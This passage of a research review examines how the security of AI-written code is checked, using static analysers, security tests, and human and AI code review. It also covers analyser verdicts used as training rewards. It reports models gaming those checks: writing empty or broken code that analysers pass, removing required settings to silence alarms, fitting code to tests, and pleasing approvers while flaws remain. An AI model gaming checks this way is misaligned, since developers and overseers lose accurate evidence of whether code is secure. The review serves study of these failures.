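Blain and Noiseux, who founded the security company Cobalt AI, gave 500 requests to each of seven models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Mistral Large, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Scout. They left out stronger models such as Claude Opus. Their tool, COBALT, searches each program for suspicious patterns. When it can express a pattern as a formula, it passes the formula to Z3.

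COBALT flagged 55.8% of the 3,500 programs. The rate ranged from 48.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 62.4% for GPT-4o. Z3 produced a witness for only 1,055 findings, so at most 30% of the programs had a proven flaw. The other findings were pattern matches, which can be false positives. The researchers chose tasks where mistakes are likely, and the share flagged varied from 25% for cryptography to 87% for integer arithmetic.

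They also tried to exploit seven of the findings and succeeded with six, including four memory errors and an SQL injection. This confirms that some of the flaws are real, but seven hand-picked examples are weak evidence about the other findings.

The researchers compared COBALT with ordinary tools on a smaller set of 250 programs from five models. COBALT flagged 162 of them and had a witness for 90. Semgrep, a pattern-matching tool that can also do some data tracking, and Bandit together flagged 19. CodeQL found none of the 90 proven flaws. In the 87 C programs, Cppcheck and the Clang Static Analyzer found nothing, and FlawFinder flagged four. Together, the six tools flagged only two of the 90 proven cases, and both alarms were about a different risky function.

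This comparison favours COBALT, which could not miss any of the 90 because it had selected them. CodeQL's overflow queries also look for an untrusted value that reaches the calculation, and a short function may not show where *n* comes from. Some of the missing warnings may therefore reflect a stricter definition of a flaw. Even so, a developer who relied on these tools would have had almost no warning about this kind of arithmetic.

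On the same 50 requests, an instruction to write secure code lowered the share of flagged programs from 64.8% to 60.8%, a drop of ten programs out of 250. Mistral Large improved by 12 percentage points, while Llama 3.3 got slightly worse. A similar instruction helped GPT-5.6 Sol much more on LSCBench, so the small gain may not apply to newer models.

The researchers then asked each model to review its own proven failures. The models recognised 70 of 89 (78.7%), ranging from 12 of 18 for GPT-4o to all 17 for Mistral Large. They could evidently detect some flaws that they had not avoided when writing the code. But the test included no secure programs, so a model that called everything vulnerable would have scored 100%.

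### How often the tools are right

A fairer test includes both flawed and sound code. *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (Tang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) used 10,000 versions of C and C++ projects with a known flaw and 10,000 fixed versions. It counted a version as flagged if the tool reported anything in the files changed by the fix. For *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026), trained reviewers labeled 1,080 programs written by GPT-4o, of which 39% were vulnerable. *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2025) included a manual check of a small sample and reported results for 42 programs, half of them vulnerable.

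| Study | Tool | Vulnerable programs flagged | Fixed or sound programs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | CodeQL, 2026 version | 21% | 21% |
| Tang and colleagues | Infer, 2024 version | 10% | 5% |
| Tang and colleagues | Semgrep | 47% | 48% |
| Firouzi and Ghafari | CodeQL | 34% | About 11% |
| Firouzi and Ghafari | Semgrep | 54% | About 32% |
| Dai and colleagues | CodeQL | 2 of 21 | 0 of 21 |
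| Dai and colleagues | Bandit | 3 of 21 | 2 of 21 |
| Dai and colleagues | Bearer | 9 of 21 | 6 of 21 |

The false-alarm rates for GPT-4o's programs follow from the published precision and detection rates.

On the C and C++ projects, alarms from CodeQL and Semgrep were almost useless for telling whether a version still had its known flaw. For example, the developers of HAProxy, a program that distributes web traffic among servers, fixed a flaw by rejecting an empty Content-Length header. A 2024 version of CodeQL flagged the code both before and after the fix because it warned about a possible overflow on another line, which the fix didn't change. Under Tang and colleagues' rule, the warning before the fix counts as a detection and the one after it as a false alarm, even though CodeQL never found the flaw.

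Some alarms on fixed versions may concern other real flaws, so 21% is not a pure false-alarm rate. The detection rates also overstate how well the tools found the known flaws. When the researchers examined the cases where performance had dropped most, only 6 of 39 CodeQL findings touched a line that the fix had changed. Newer versions of CodeQL flagged more vulnerable code, up from 7% with the 2021 version, but alarms on fixed code rose just as much. A lack of alarms can also mislead, because in 79% of cases Semgrep reported a successful run even though it had trouble reading part of the code or ran out of time.

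The tools did better on GPT-4o's short programs but still misjudged many of them. Semgrep classified 60% of the programs as secure and the reviewers classified 61% as secure, but they often disagreed about which ones. Firouzi and Ghafari report that Semgrep was right about 65% of the programs and CodeQL about 61%. However, the precision and detection rates they report imply about 63% and 68%, so it is uncertain which tool was more accurate. Classifying every program as secure would have been right 61% of the time.

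Static analyzers also raise many irrelevant alerts on large projects. *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* (2026) ran CodeQL on 167 versions of Java projects with known flaws. The ten noisiest queries produced 19,456 alerts unrelated to those flaws, or about 117 per version, though some may point to other problems.

More specific queries can help. In *QLCoder* (2025), CodeQL's standard queries detected 20% of 130 known flaws, with an average precision of 5.5%. QLCoder writes a new query for each known flaw, and in 53.4% of its cases the query flagged the vulnerable version of the code but not the fixed one. Such queries are useful for finding further copies of a flaw, but only after someone has discovered it.

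### Analysers as judges

Researchers often use these tools to measure how secure AI-written code is. The resulting "vulnerability rate" is the share of programs that a tool flags, as *SecDrift* (2026) acknowledges about its own figures, so it depends on the tool. Dai and colleagues ran three analysers on the same programs written by GPT-4o. CodeQL found no flaw in 99% of them, Bandit in 75%, and Bearer in 64%.

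Even a manual check can leave room for disagreement. Dai and colleagues criticise CodeQL for passing a program that runs a script chosen by its user, but the task was to run "the provided backup shell script". The program works as intended if only an administrator can choose the script, but has a serious flaw if any visitor can.

An analyser also finds no flaws in code that does nothing. In one case, CodeGuard+, a method that steers a model towards safer code, left only the imports and the first line of a function. PromSec, which revises the request until Bandit finds no flaw, had a similar problem with GPT-3.5. It raised the share of programs that passed Bandit from 75% to 85% and Bearer from 64% to 73%, but the share that passed the functional tests fell from 51% to 32%. The share that passed those tests and all three analysers fell from 32% to 24%.

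*How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) used a static analyser and security tests to evaluate three methods for making models write safer code. Scores were much lower with the security tests than with the analyser.

| Method | No flaw found by CodeQL | Passed functional and security tests | Did not run correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 66% | 6% | 46% |
| SafeCoder | 65% | 3% | 37% |
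| PromSec | 98% | 13% | 60% |

Tessa and colleagues conclude that CodeQL overestimated security by a factor of 7 to 22. That figure mixes insecure code with broken code, and CodeQL is not meant to check whether code works. But broken code does not explain the whole gap. Another 27% of PromSec's programs ran but failed the tests, while CodeQL flagged fewer than 2% of all PromSec's programs. Some of those failures may have been functional, and the models were small or old.

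Whether a training method appears to make code safer can depend on how security is measured. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested a small Qwen model before and after SafeCoder training. The model's security score rose from 62% to 68% on CyberSecEval, which searches code for insecure patterns, but the score fell from 34% to 19% on CWEval, which runs attacks. The benchmarks use different tasks, but SafeCoder also made the model's code less likely to work, which a pattern search cannot detect.

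### Security findings as a training reward

These weaknesses matter more when an analyser's verdict becomes a reward, because training favours anything that keeps the analyser quiet. Sijwali and Saha used the reward

0.6 × functional score + 0.4 × security score,

where the security score comes from Bandit. They tested four versions of a small model on 20 competition problems each, and Bandit found nothing in any of the programs. Every program therefore received the same 0.4 points for security. If the training programs were equally clean, the security term taught the model nothing.

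The low number of findings was partly due to the problems, since a program that reads a few numbers and prints an answer has little opportunity for a security flaw. Static analysis also tends to report no flaws in broken code. In the researchers' earlier comparison of three models, StarCoder2 had the highest share of programs without a finding (99.7%), although only 20% of its programs had valid syntax.

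Wu, Du and colleagues rejected ordinary analysers for their method, SecCoderX, because they considered these tools too slow, too limited in the flaws they cover, and often unable to handle incomplete code. They instead trained a model to judge whether a program has a particular type of flaw. The model detected 81% of the flaws across four test sets, but only 59% of its alarms were correct.

To stop the coding model from earning rewards with empty programs, they compared each new program with the one the model had written before training. The reward is

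format + security + length + security × length × (1 + similarity).

Correct formatting is worth 1 point, and security is worth 2 if the judge finds no flaw. Length is worth 1 if the program is between 30% shorter and 50% longer than the original, and −2 if it is much shorter or longer. Similarity measures how alike the two programs are in structure, from 0 to 1. The table shows the calculation for four possible cases.

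| Program | Security | Length | Similarity | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still has the flaw, same length | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Secure, similar length | 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 7.6 |
| Empty | 2 | −2 | 0 | −3 |
| Secure, 60% longer | 2 | −2 | 0.5 | −5 |

The empty program now scores lower than the flawed one, as intended. But a secure program that is 60% longer scores even lower, so the reward could discourage long repairs, such as replacing an empty trust manager with a key store. A program with similar length and structure also might still not work.

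The method roughly preserved the code's functionality. On CWEval, the Qwen model's security score rose from 34% to 39%, while the average share of functional tests it passed fell from 60% to 56%. Removing the length term did not reduce functional correctness, so the experiment does not confirm that the term prevented empty programs.

Quan and colleagues reward individual tokens instead. A teacher model marks the tokens that make a program secure, such as those in a bounds check, and each earns a bonus. If the teacher finds a flaw, it spreads a penalty evenly over the whole program. Their 7-billion-parameter model's joint pass rate on C and C++ tasks rose from 28.9% to 38.5%, compared with 30.8% for the same training without token rewards. The published scores are consistent with a set of 52 tasks, so the full gain would be about five tasks. General coding did not get worse, and the score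 on one benchmark rose from 65.9% to 69.5%.

In *SecCodePRM*, Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2026) left the coding model unchanged and trained a separate model on labels from analysers and experts to score each block of code from −1 (vulnerable) to 1 (safe). The overall score gives risky blocks much more weight. If two blocks each score 0.9 and a third scores −0.8, the plain average is 0.33, which hides the dangerous block, but the weighted score can be about −0.69.

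The researchers used these scores to choose among 20 candidate programs for each CWEval task. The share of programs that worked rose by 11 percentage points, and the joint pass rate rose by 13. General programming scores mostly held steady or improved slightly. However, choosing candidates with a general-purpose scoring model also beat the baseline by a wide margin, so only part of the gain comes from the security labels. Unlike the training methods, this method also needs extra computation for each request, because the coding model must generate many candidates.

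## Review by experts and by AI reviewers

Tests and analyser rules check for flaws that someone has already described. A reviewer who knows how attackers work can also notice flaws that nobody has written down, such as an online shop accepting an order for minus three items and paying the customer.

In code review, someone other than the author reads a proposed change before it joins the project. Review by a security expert depends on human judgement, as approval does, but the expert looks for flaws, knows the common attacks and, unlike someone who upvotes code, has to give a reason that others can check. For example, an expert who rejects the empty trust manager can point to the method that never raises an exception and explain how an attacker would use it.

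Everyday code review is often closer to approval than to a check of technical correctness. *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) cites a study of Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, by di Biase and colleagues. Only about 1% of the project's review comments concerned possible security flaws. Many changes have no such flaw, so the figure does not show how many flaws reviewers missed.

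### Reviewers searching for known flaws

Researchers can measure what reviewers miss by giving them code with known flaws. In 2013, Edmundson and colleagues had 30 hired developers search a small web application by hand. The application had seven flaws, which allowed SQL injection, cross-site scripting or cross-site request forgery (an attack in which another website makes a visitor's browser send an unwanted request). None of the developers found all seven.

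*Towards Evidence-Based Assessment of Factors Contributing to the Introduction and Detection*, a dissertation from the University of California, Berkeley, covers the same experiment. It reports that the reviewers were generally ineffective, that their performance varied widely, and that neither experience nor education predicted it. With only 30 people, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from experience. Reviewers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, so some of their apparent skill may have been a greater willingness to report possible flaws.

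Braz, Fregnan and colleagues asked 146 people, most of them software developers, to review about 140 lines of Java for managing employees' holidays, without mentioning security at first. For 80 of them, the code inserted an employee's number directly into a database query, which allowed SQL injection. For the other 66, it failed to check an amount, so an employee could gain an advantage by entering a negative number. Both flaws come from trusting a user's input, but 52 reviewers (65%) found the SQL injection and only 14 (21%) found the missing check. Many who found the SQL injection said that it was a common flaw or that they had seen it before.

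The researchers then warned everyone that the code had a vulnerability, without naming it, and invited those who had missed it to look again. This time 13 of the remaining 28 found the SQL injection, but only 7 of the remaining 52 found the missing check. Nobody found an ordinary bug in the same code on the second look, so the warning seems to have changed what people looked for, not just given them more time. In total, 60 of the 146 reviewers never found the vulnerability, and some of them had mistaken the ordinary bug for it.

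A second experiment, *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022), gave some reviewers the instruction from the start. The 150 participants read 160 lines of Java for registering users on a website. The code hashed passwords with MD5, and if a database query failed, it wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. Some reviewers also received a security checklist, either a general one with 22 items or one with seven items chosen to fit this code.

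| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the password in the log | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security flaws | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with the general checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with the short checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

The study reports that reviewers told to focus on security were eight times more likely to find a flaw. That figure is a ratio of odds, meaning flaws found divided by flaws missed. The instruction alone raised the share of flaws found from 12% to 54%, a little more than four times. This is a large effect for one sentence, though reviewers still missed almost half of the flaws.

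The checklists made no significant difference, even though both had items that pointed to the two flaws. Some reviewers did not know that MD5 was unsafe for passwords, and others overlooked the line that wrote to the log. The only uninstructed reviewer who found the logging flaw worked at a bank that warned its staff about this mistake.

The two experiments suggest that an instruction mainly helps people use what they already know. It worked well for MD5 and SQL injection, which are well known, and poorly for the negative amount, where reviewers had to work out the attack. The developers who compared pairs of programs in CodePrefBench were also asked about security, and usually saw no difference. An indirect reminder may help even less. In *Influences of developers' perspectives on their engagement with security in code*, researchers primed 124 freelance developers to think of themselves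 in one of three social roles, and this did not significantly change their reviews.

### Experience and the size of the change

Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021), in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, studied code reviews from Chromium OS, the open-source basis of Google's operating system for laptops. They compared 516 reviews in which someone caught a security flaw with 374 in which reviewers missed one.

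Reviewers caught all 53 uses of C functions known to be dangerous, such as `strcpy`, which copies text without checking that it fits. They caught only 9 of the 81 flaws in input checking and 8 of the 66 in access control. A reviewer can spot a dangerous function on a single line but has to understand much more of the program to notice that a check is missing. These figures help compare types of flaw, but they are not true detection rates, because the researchers collected the reviews that caught flaws separately from those that missed them, and could include a missed flaw only if someone later found it.

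Reviewers were more likely to miss a flaw when a change touched more directories, and the number of directories was the best predictor of a miss. Longer reviews and a reviewer's earlier work on the same file were associated with better detection. Small changes are probably easier to understand, but they may also be simpler in ways the researchers did not measure.

People who had done more reviews in total were less likely to catch flaws. Paul and colleagues suggest that busy reviewers may get tired or hurry. In the 2021 experiment, by contrast, people who frequently reviewed code did better, as did those who thought about vulnerabilities when writing their own code. Years of professional work made no significant difference. Familiarity with the particular code and attack therefore seems to help more than seniority.

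### CriticGPT and planted bugs

An AI model may be able to recognize more types of attack than most developers, and it does not get tired. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) tests AI code review with CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model that OpenAI trained to comment on code written by ChatGPT. The researchers hoped its comments would help the contractors whose ratings OpenAI uses in training.

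OpenAI asked contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe each one. The contractors, who already knew what was wrong with the altered code, then rated several critiques of it. OpenAI trained a reward model on these ratings and used it to train CriticGPT.

In one example, ChatGPT wrote a function that was supposed to open files only inside the folder `/safedir`. The code checked whether the file's path began with `/safedir`, but `/safedir_private/passwords` also begins that way, so an attacker could read files in a different folder. CriticGPT identified the flaw and recommended a function that compares whole folder names.

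CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the same code, although the contractors typically had five years of Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each program. For errors ChatGPT had made on its own, raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to a person's 63% of the time. The researchers explain that the contractors wrote shorter reviews and sometimes did not know the library involved. The researchers also expect that some people could outperform the model, so the result applies to ordinary paid raters and not to security specialists.

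The main drawback was that CriticGPT invented bugs and raised trivial complaints more often than people did. Contractors who started from its critique and edited it caught about as many bugs as the model alone, with fewer invented ones. The researchers could also adjust the balance by generating several critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + *w* × number of problems raised.

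A larger *w* favours longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also report more false ones. The same trade-off appeared among the hired reviewers of 2013.

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a rater had called "flawless", most of which were not about code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, another person checked the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, that person agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second rater judged "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% received similarly low ratings. A persuasive critique may have swayed some people, but the gap suggests that raters had approved many answers with real faults.

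### AI reviewers in everyday use

CriticGPT reviewed only short programs. Newer reviewers can search a whole project and run its code, which OpenAI found helped GPT-5 catch more critical problems with fewer false alarms. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that by October 2025 OpenAI's reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests (changes that developers propose to a project) a day from outside the company. CriticGPT's contractors took 50 minutes to review a short program. At that rate, one day's pull requests would take a person more than 10,000 eight-hour working days.

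Research on AI reviewers mostly examines how developers respond to them. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) studied 54,713 comments by three AI reviewers on popular Python projects. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examined 278,790 review conversations in 300 projects and checked which suggestions ended up in the code.

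| Study | Reviewer | What counted as success | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cynthia and colleagues | GitHub Copilot | Someone marked the discussion as resolved | 73% |
| Cynthia and colleagues | Cursor | The same | 67% |
| Cynthia and colleagues | OpenAI's Codex | The same | 55% |
| Trębacz and colleagues | OpenAI's reviewer, within the company | The author changed the code | 53% |
| Zhong and colleagues | AI reviewers | The project adopted the suggested code | 17% |
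| Zhong and colleagues | People | The project adopted the suggested code | 57% |

Much of the variation comes from differing definitions. A developer can mark a discussion as resolved without changing anything, or fix a problem without using the code the reviewer suggested. The comparison within the last study is more informative because it applies the same definition to people and AI. Even there, AI reviewers may have made many minor suggestions that a person would have left out.

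Developers' replies give a rough idea of how common false alarms are. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions that nobody had marked as resolved. In 114, the developer had accepted the comment. In 112, the developer replied that the code was deliberate, and in 67 the comment was wrong. For example, one reviewer warned that a check was missing when it was four lines above. But developers had replied to only about 7% of unresolved comments, and the comments without replies may have been different.

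None of these figures include the flaws that reviewers missed. Those can be counted by testing reviewers on code with known flaws, and recent models do well on such tests. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that on CyberGym, an academic benchmark, models went from finding under 20% of the flaws at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. This is strong evidence that models can find flaws, but searching for a flaw is a different task from reviewing a routine change. The tasks of the instructed and uninstructed reviewers in the experiments by Braz and colleagues differed in a similar way.

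AI reviewers may also miss the same flaws as the models that wrote the code. Zhong and colleagues found that when an AI agent was the first to comment on code by an AI agent, it was reviewing its own work in 94% of cases. Blain and Noiseux found that models recognised most of the proven flaws in their own code. At OpenAI, however, authors changed the code after 46% of the AI reviewer's comments on pull requests written entirely by Codex, compared with 53% for pull requests written by people. When Trębacz and colleagues gave the reviewer less computation, its ability to find known problems also fell faster on code by Codex than on code by people.

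### Training a reviewer on developers' reactions

A training reward based on whether developers accept review comments would be another approval signal, measuring their opinion of the review rather than of the code. Such a reward is tempting because companies can easily record these reactions.

Trębacz and colleagues describe a better target. A comment is worth making if

*P* × (cost saved) − (cost of checking) − (1 − *P*) × (cost of a false alarm)

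is above zero, where *P* is the probability that the comment is correct. Suppose that checking a comment takes ten minutes and that a false alarm does as much harm as losing another ten. For a bug that would waste an hour, the comment is worthwhile if *P* is above 29%. For a security flaw that would cost 2,000 minutes of emergency work, it is worthwhile if *P* is above 1%. Serious flaws therefore justify many more false alarms.

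A reward based on reactions has no such adjustment. As with Cursor's Tab model, the reviewer would get more reward by commenting only when the chance of acceptance is above a fixed threshold. Suppose the threshold is 50% and developers accept 40% of correct warnings about log injection, because most do not think forged log entries matter. The reviewer would learn not to report log injection even when it detects the flaw with certainty.

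Reactions also depend on how easy a comment is to act on. Cynthia and colleagues found that the best predictor of a useful comment, by their measure, was suggested code that the developer could apply directly. Long comments did worse. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in more than 22,000 comments from 16 tools. A reviewer trained on these reactions might learn to be clear and practical, which would be an improvement, but it might also learn to give small corrections rather than warnings that need a long explanation or a redesign.

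Developers' reactions are a reasonable guide to false alarms, since people complain about comments that waste their time. They provide almost no information about missed flaws, because a developer who receives a clean review has nothing to object to. Trębacz and colleagues report that over 80% of reactions to OpenAI's reviewer were positive and warn that teams may start to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

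OpenAI deliberately lets its AI code reviewer miss some problems to reduce false alarms, because developers tend to switch off a noisy tool. This tradeoff is sensible for a tool that developers can choose not to use. When training models to write code, OpenAI uses separate automatic checks that aim to catch as many mistakes as possible, even if they raise more false alarms. Developers' tolerance for noise therefore doesn't determine how strictly the models' code is judged.

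Planted bugs are another safeguard, since a reviewer that overlooks one has clearly made a mistake. When McAleese and colleagues trained critics only on code without planted bugs, the critics did much worse. The researchers suspected that raters who did not know what was wrong with the code agreed less about which critique was better. However, planted bugs differ from natural ones, and people can plant only the kinds of flaw they know.

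### Limits on reviewers' time

AI agents can propose code faster than people can read it. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) notes that OpenAI's Codex opened more than 400,000 pull requests on GitHub within two months of its release. It also cites studies which found that most AI-written pull requests received no review. According to *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), Duma and colleagues found that AI agents did a substantial part of the reviewing that took place. The people involved often directed the agent instead of checking its code independently.

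Projects did not necessarily merge most of that code unread, since some of the pull requests were never merged and a developer may read a change without commenting. Human-written changes often receive little discussion too. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) describes a study by Khelifi and colleagues in which the typical pull request had no comments on specific lines, whether a person or an agent wrote it. People did, however, intervene in a smaller share of the agents' requests. Many of these studies also use the same dataset and reach conflicting conclusions depending on which projects they include.

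Much of the work remains after a flaw is found, as Anthropic's Project Glasswing illustrates. Since April 2026, companies and open-source developers in the project have used Anthropic's Mythos model to search important software for vulnerabilities. By October, Anthropic had identified more than 29,000 possible flaws in open-source projects but had checked only about 6,000 by hand. It called human capacity the bottleneck.

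Anthropic publishes a ledger of these findings. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a critical review by a security company, counted 37,966 findings in November. Anthropic had made 7,349 of them public and marked 217 as fixed. Since September, the ledger had gained almost 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. The fixes amount to about 3% of the public findings and less than 1% of the total. The second percentage overstates the maintainers' delay, because the total includes flaws that nobody has told them about.

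The ledger probably understates the number of repairs. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own software. The article accepts part of VulnCheck's criticism but argues that another part misreads Anthropic's figures.

Sorting real flaws from false ones also causes some of the delay. Anthropic says 94.2% of its findings prove correct, but VulnCheck doubts this and notes that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, each of which they had to examine first. Those reports may have been less reliable than findings that Anthropic had reviewed by hand, because they came from a newer Anthropic service that, according to VulnCheck, leaves more of the checking to maintainers.

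## The correctives compared on the same code

Detection rates from separate studies are hard to compare because each study used its own set of programs. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 avoided this problem by applying two or more checks to the same code. The checks often flagged different programs.

### Web services tested in three ways

For the University of Turku thesis *Security Analysis of LLM-Generated Web API Backends*, Khan (2026) had GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro write 75 small web services. The services handled logins, documents with different access rights, file uploads, payments, and notifications from other programs. Khan ran Bandit and Semgrep on the code, then started each service and used the scanner Schemathesis to send it valid and invalid requests. Finally, Khan read the code of 30 services and attacked them by hand.

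| Method | Services | Findings | Typical finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static analysis, after removing false alarms | 75 | 107 | A password written into the code |
| Scan of the running service | 75 | 161 | A crash on unusual input |
| Manual testing | 30 | 45 | A user can read or change something they shouldn't |

The static tools flagged 61 of the 75 services, but about a third of their alarms were false, and most of the real ones concerned configuration. Manual testing found flaws in the services' logic. In some of the document services, a request to create an account could include the user's role, so anyone could sign up as an administrator. This flaw involved no dangerous function call for the static tools to report. As *SPLASH* (2026) points out, analysers are good at finding dangerous code, but a missing check often leaves no pattern for a rule to match.

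One payment service checked that an order was unpaid and then charged the customer, but did not lock the order in between. Two simultaneous requests could both pass the check, and the customer would pay twice. A functional test with a single payment would not reveal this flaw.

Static analysis found 52 of its 107 issues in the document services, but the scanner found only 16 of its 161 there. The scanner could not log in to these services, so it tested only what was open to everyone. Khan explains that only administrators could create accounts, which is hard to reconcile with the sign-up flaw.

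For manual testing, Khan chose the three services with the fewest automated findings and the three with the most from each of the five tasks. Nine of the 15 services with the fewest findings were vulnerable, compared with 13 of the 15 with the most. The automated results may therefore help indicate which services are vulnerable, though the samples are too small to be sure. Eight of the 14 services with no static findings were vulnerable. Khan writes that several services with no automated findings at all failed the manual tests, but the thesis lists only two such services, and both passed.

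### Alarms compared with attacks

*Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) compares alarms from Bandit and Semgrep with other evidence about the same working programs. That evidence came from live attacks for BaxBench, security tests for SecEvalPlus, and an AI judge for RiskyPy, a set of tasks chosen because analysers tend to flag the solutions. The table gives the results for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the strongest of the three models tested.

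| Benchmark | Working programs that were insecure | Flagged programs that were insecure | Insecure programs that the tools flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaxBench | 41% | 39% | 32% |
| SecEvalPlus | 62% | 75% | 4% |
| RiskyPy | 46% | 48% | 94% |

On BaxBench and RiskyPy, programs the tools flagged were about as likely to be insecure as working programs in general. The alarms were more informative on SecEvalPlus, but there were only about a dozen. The BaxBench result is partly unfair to the tools, because their most common alarm was about a network setting that the task required. Removing the rule that triggers it might make the remaining alarms more useful.

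The researchers also gave the alarms to the models, while the models were writing code or afterwards. On RiskyPy, they tested four ways of doing this with three models. The share of programs that worked and raised no alarm rose significantly in all 12 comparisons, but the share that worked and that the judge rated secure rose significantly in only two. On BaxBench, one method led the models to remove the required network setting in 79 of 83 cases, even though the instructions gave the task priority over the alarm.

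In *Beyond Static Guarantees*, Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026) started with 654 Python programs in which Bandit and Semgrep had found no flaws. An AI model flagged possible flaws in 235 of them. The same model then wrote and ran attacks, which confirmed at least one flaw in 83 programs, or 13% of the 654.

Most of the confirmed flaws came from a collection of deliberately risky programs, so this figure is not an estimate for ordinary code. Nobody checked the model's findings by hand, and a model that wrongly flags a flaw may also wrongly confirm it. It confirmed all 29 cases it had flagged for weak random numbers, perhaps by showing only that the generator was of a predictable type. But it never attacked the 419 programs it had not flagged, so some of those may also be vulnerable.

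### Tests and proof on C++ programs

*The Illusion of Safety* (Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues, 2026) applied four kinds of check to 8,918 solutions to programming contest problems, written by people and three older AI models. The checks were functional tests, static analysis, sanitizers and a bounded model checker. Sanitizers report memory and arithmetic errors as a program runs. The model checker searches mathematically for an input that causes an error, but follows each loop for only a limited number of rounds.

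Among the 4,962 programs that ran at least one test, the sanitizers flagged 657 and the model checker flagged 1,280, but only 120 were flagged by both. The overlap is small partly because the model checker reached no verdict on more than half of the programs. Among those with a verdict, it flagged 59% overall and 55% of the ones the sanitizers had flagged, so a sanitizer alarm did not make a model checker alarm more likely.

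The model checker and the sanitizers each missed an overflow that the other found, for understandable reasons. The model checker flagged one program because a calculation overflows if the input is about minus two billion, which no test had tried. Contest problems usually rule out such inputs, but a public web service cannot rely on its users to avoid them. The model checker passed another program after following its loop for only ten rounds, but the sanitizers found that a counter overflowed after more than two billion rounds.

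Functional tests were more informative here than they are for flaws such as SQL injection. Of the 1,512 programs that passed every test, 2.7% triggered a sanitizer, compared with 18% of the others. Memory errors often produce wrong answers or crashes, which functional tests can detect. But the sanitizers ran on the same inputs as the tests, so neither would catch a flaw that appears only under attack.

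There is less direct evidence comparing approval with other checks. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined performance fixes that AI agents had written and projects had accepted. Of the 30 fixes it measured, 18 delivered the expected improvement, while nine made no significant difference or slowed the program. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests supplied with the fix also passed on the old code. These results concern speed rather than security, but they show that developers can accept a fix without good evidence that it works.

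### Strengths and weaknesses of each check

The costs in the table are rough, and exclude the time needed to write tests or rules.

| Check | What it observes | Flaws it catches | Flaws it misses | Cost per program | How it fails when a model is trained against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | A person's reaction to the code or its ordinary behaviour | Visible errors, awkward or unreadable code | Most security flaws | From a click to several minutes | The model learns to please, for example with short or persuasive answers, and keeps flaws nobody notices |
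| Functional tests | Results on chosen ordinary inputs | Wrong results, crashes, some memory errors | Flaws that appear only under attack | Usually seconds to minutes | The model fits the code to the tests or drops a security check they do not require |
| Security tests | Results of chosen attacks | Flaws those attacks can exploit | Attacks nobody included | Seconds to minutes with ready-made attacks; almost three minutes per suspected flaw when AI writes them | The model may block only the tested attacks, or avoid the risky feature altogether |
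| Static analysis | The source code | Dangerous calls, passwords in the code, some unsafe data flows | Missing checks and flaws in logic | Under a tenth of a second for Bandit and Semgrep; longer for deeper analysis | The model writes empty or broken code, or removes the pattern but not the flaw |
| Expert review | The code, its purpose and possible attacks | Flaws in logic and access rights, as well as known patterns | Unfamiliar attacks and details lost in large changes | Often an hour or more | The model would probably keep flaws that the experts overlook |

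### An illustration with 1,000 programs

Suppose 450 of 1,000 programs are insecure. If people accept 500 programs for reasons unrelated to security, about 225 of those will be insecure, which is still 45%.

An analyser that catches 60% of the insecure programs and wrongly flags 20% of the sound ones raises 270 + 110 = 380 alarms, of which 71% are correct. Of the 620 programs it leaves unflagged, 180 (29%) are insecure. This is a clear improvement, but a clean result does not prove that a program is secure.

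Suppose the 620 unflagged programs also go through security tests. If run on all 1,000 programs, these tests would catch 60% of the insecure ones and never fail a sound one. Their benefit depends on how many of the analyser's 180 misses they catch.

| Overlap between the two checks | Misses that the tests catch | Insecure programs left | Share of the remaining programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent misses | 108 | 72 of 512 | 14% |
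| Mostly shared misses | 27 | 153 of 593 | 26% |
| Completely shared misses | 0 | 180 of 620 | 29% |

In general, the number of insecure programs left is

450 × (1 − *a*) × (1 − *b*),

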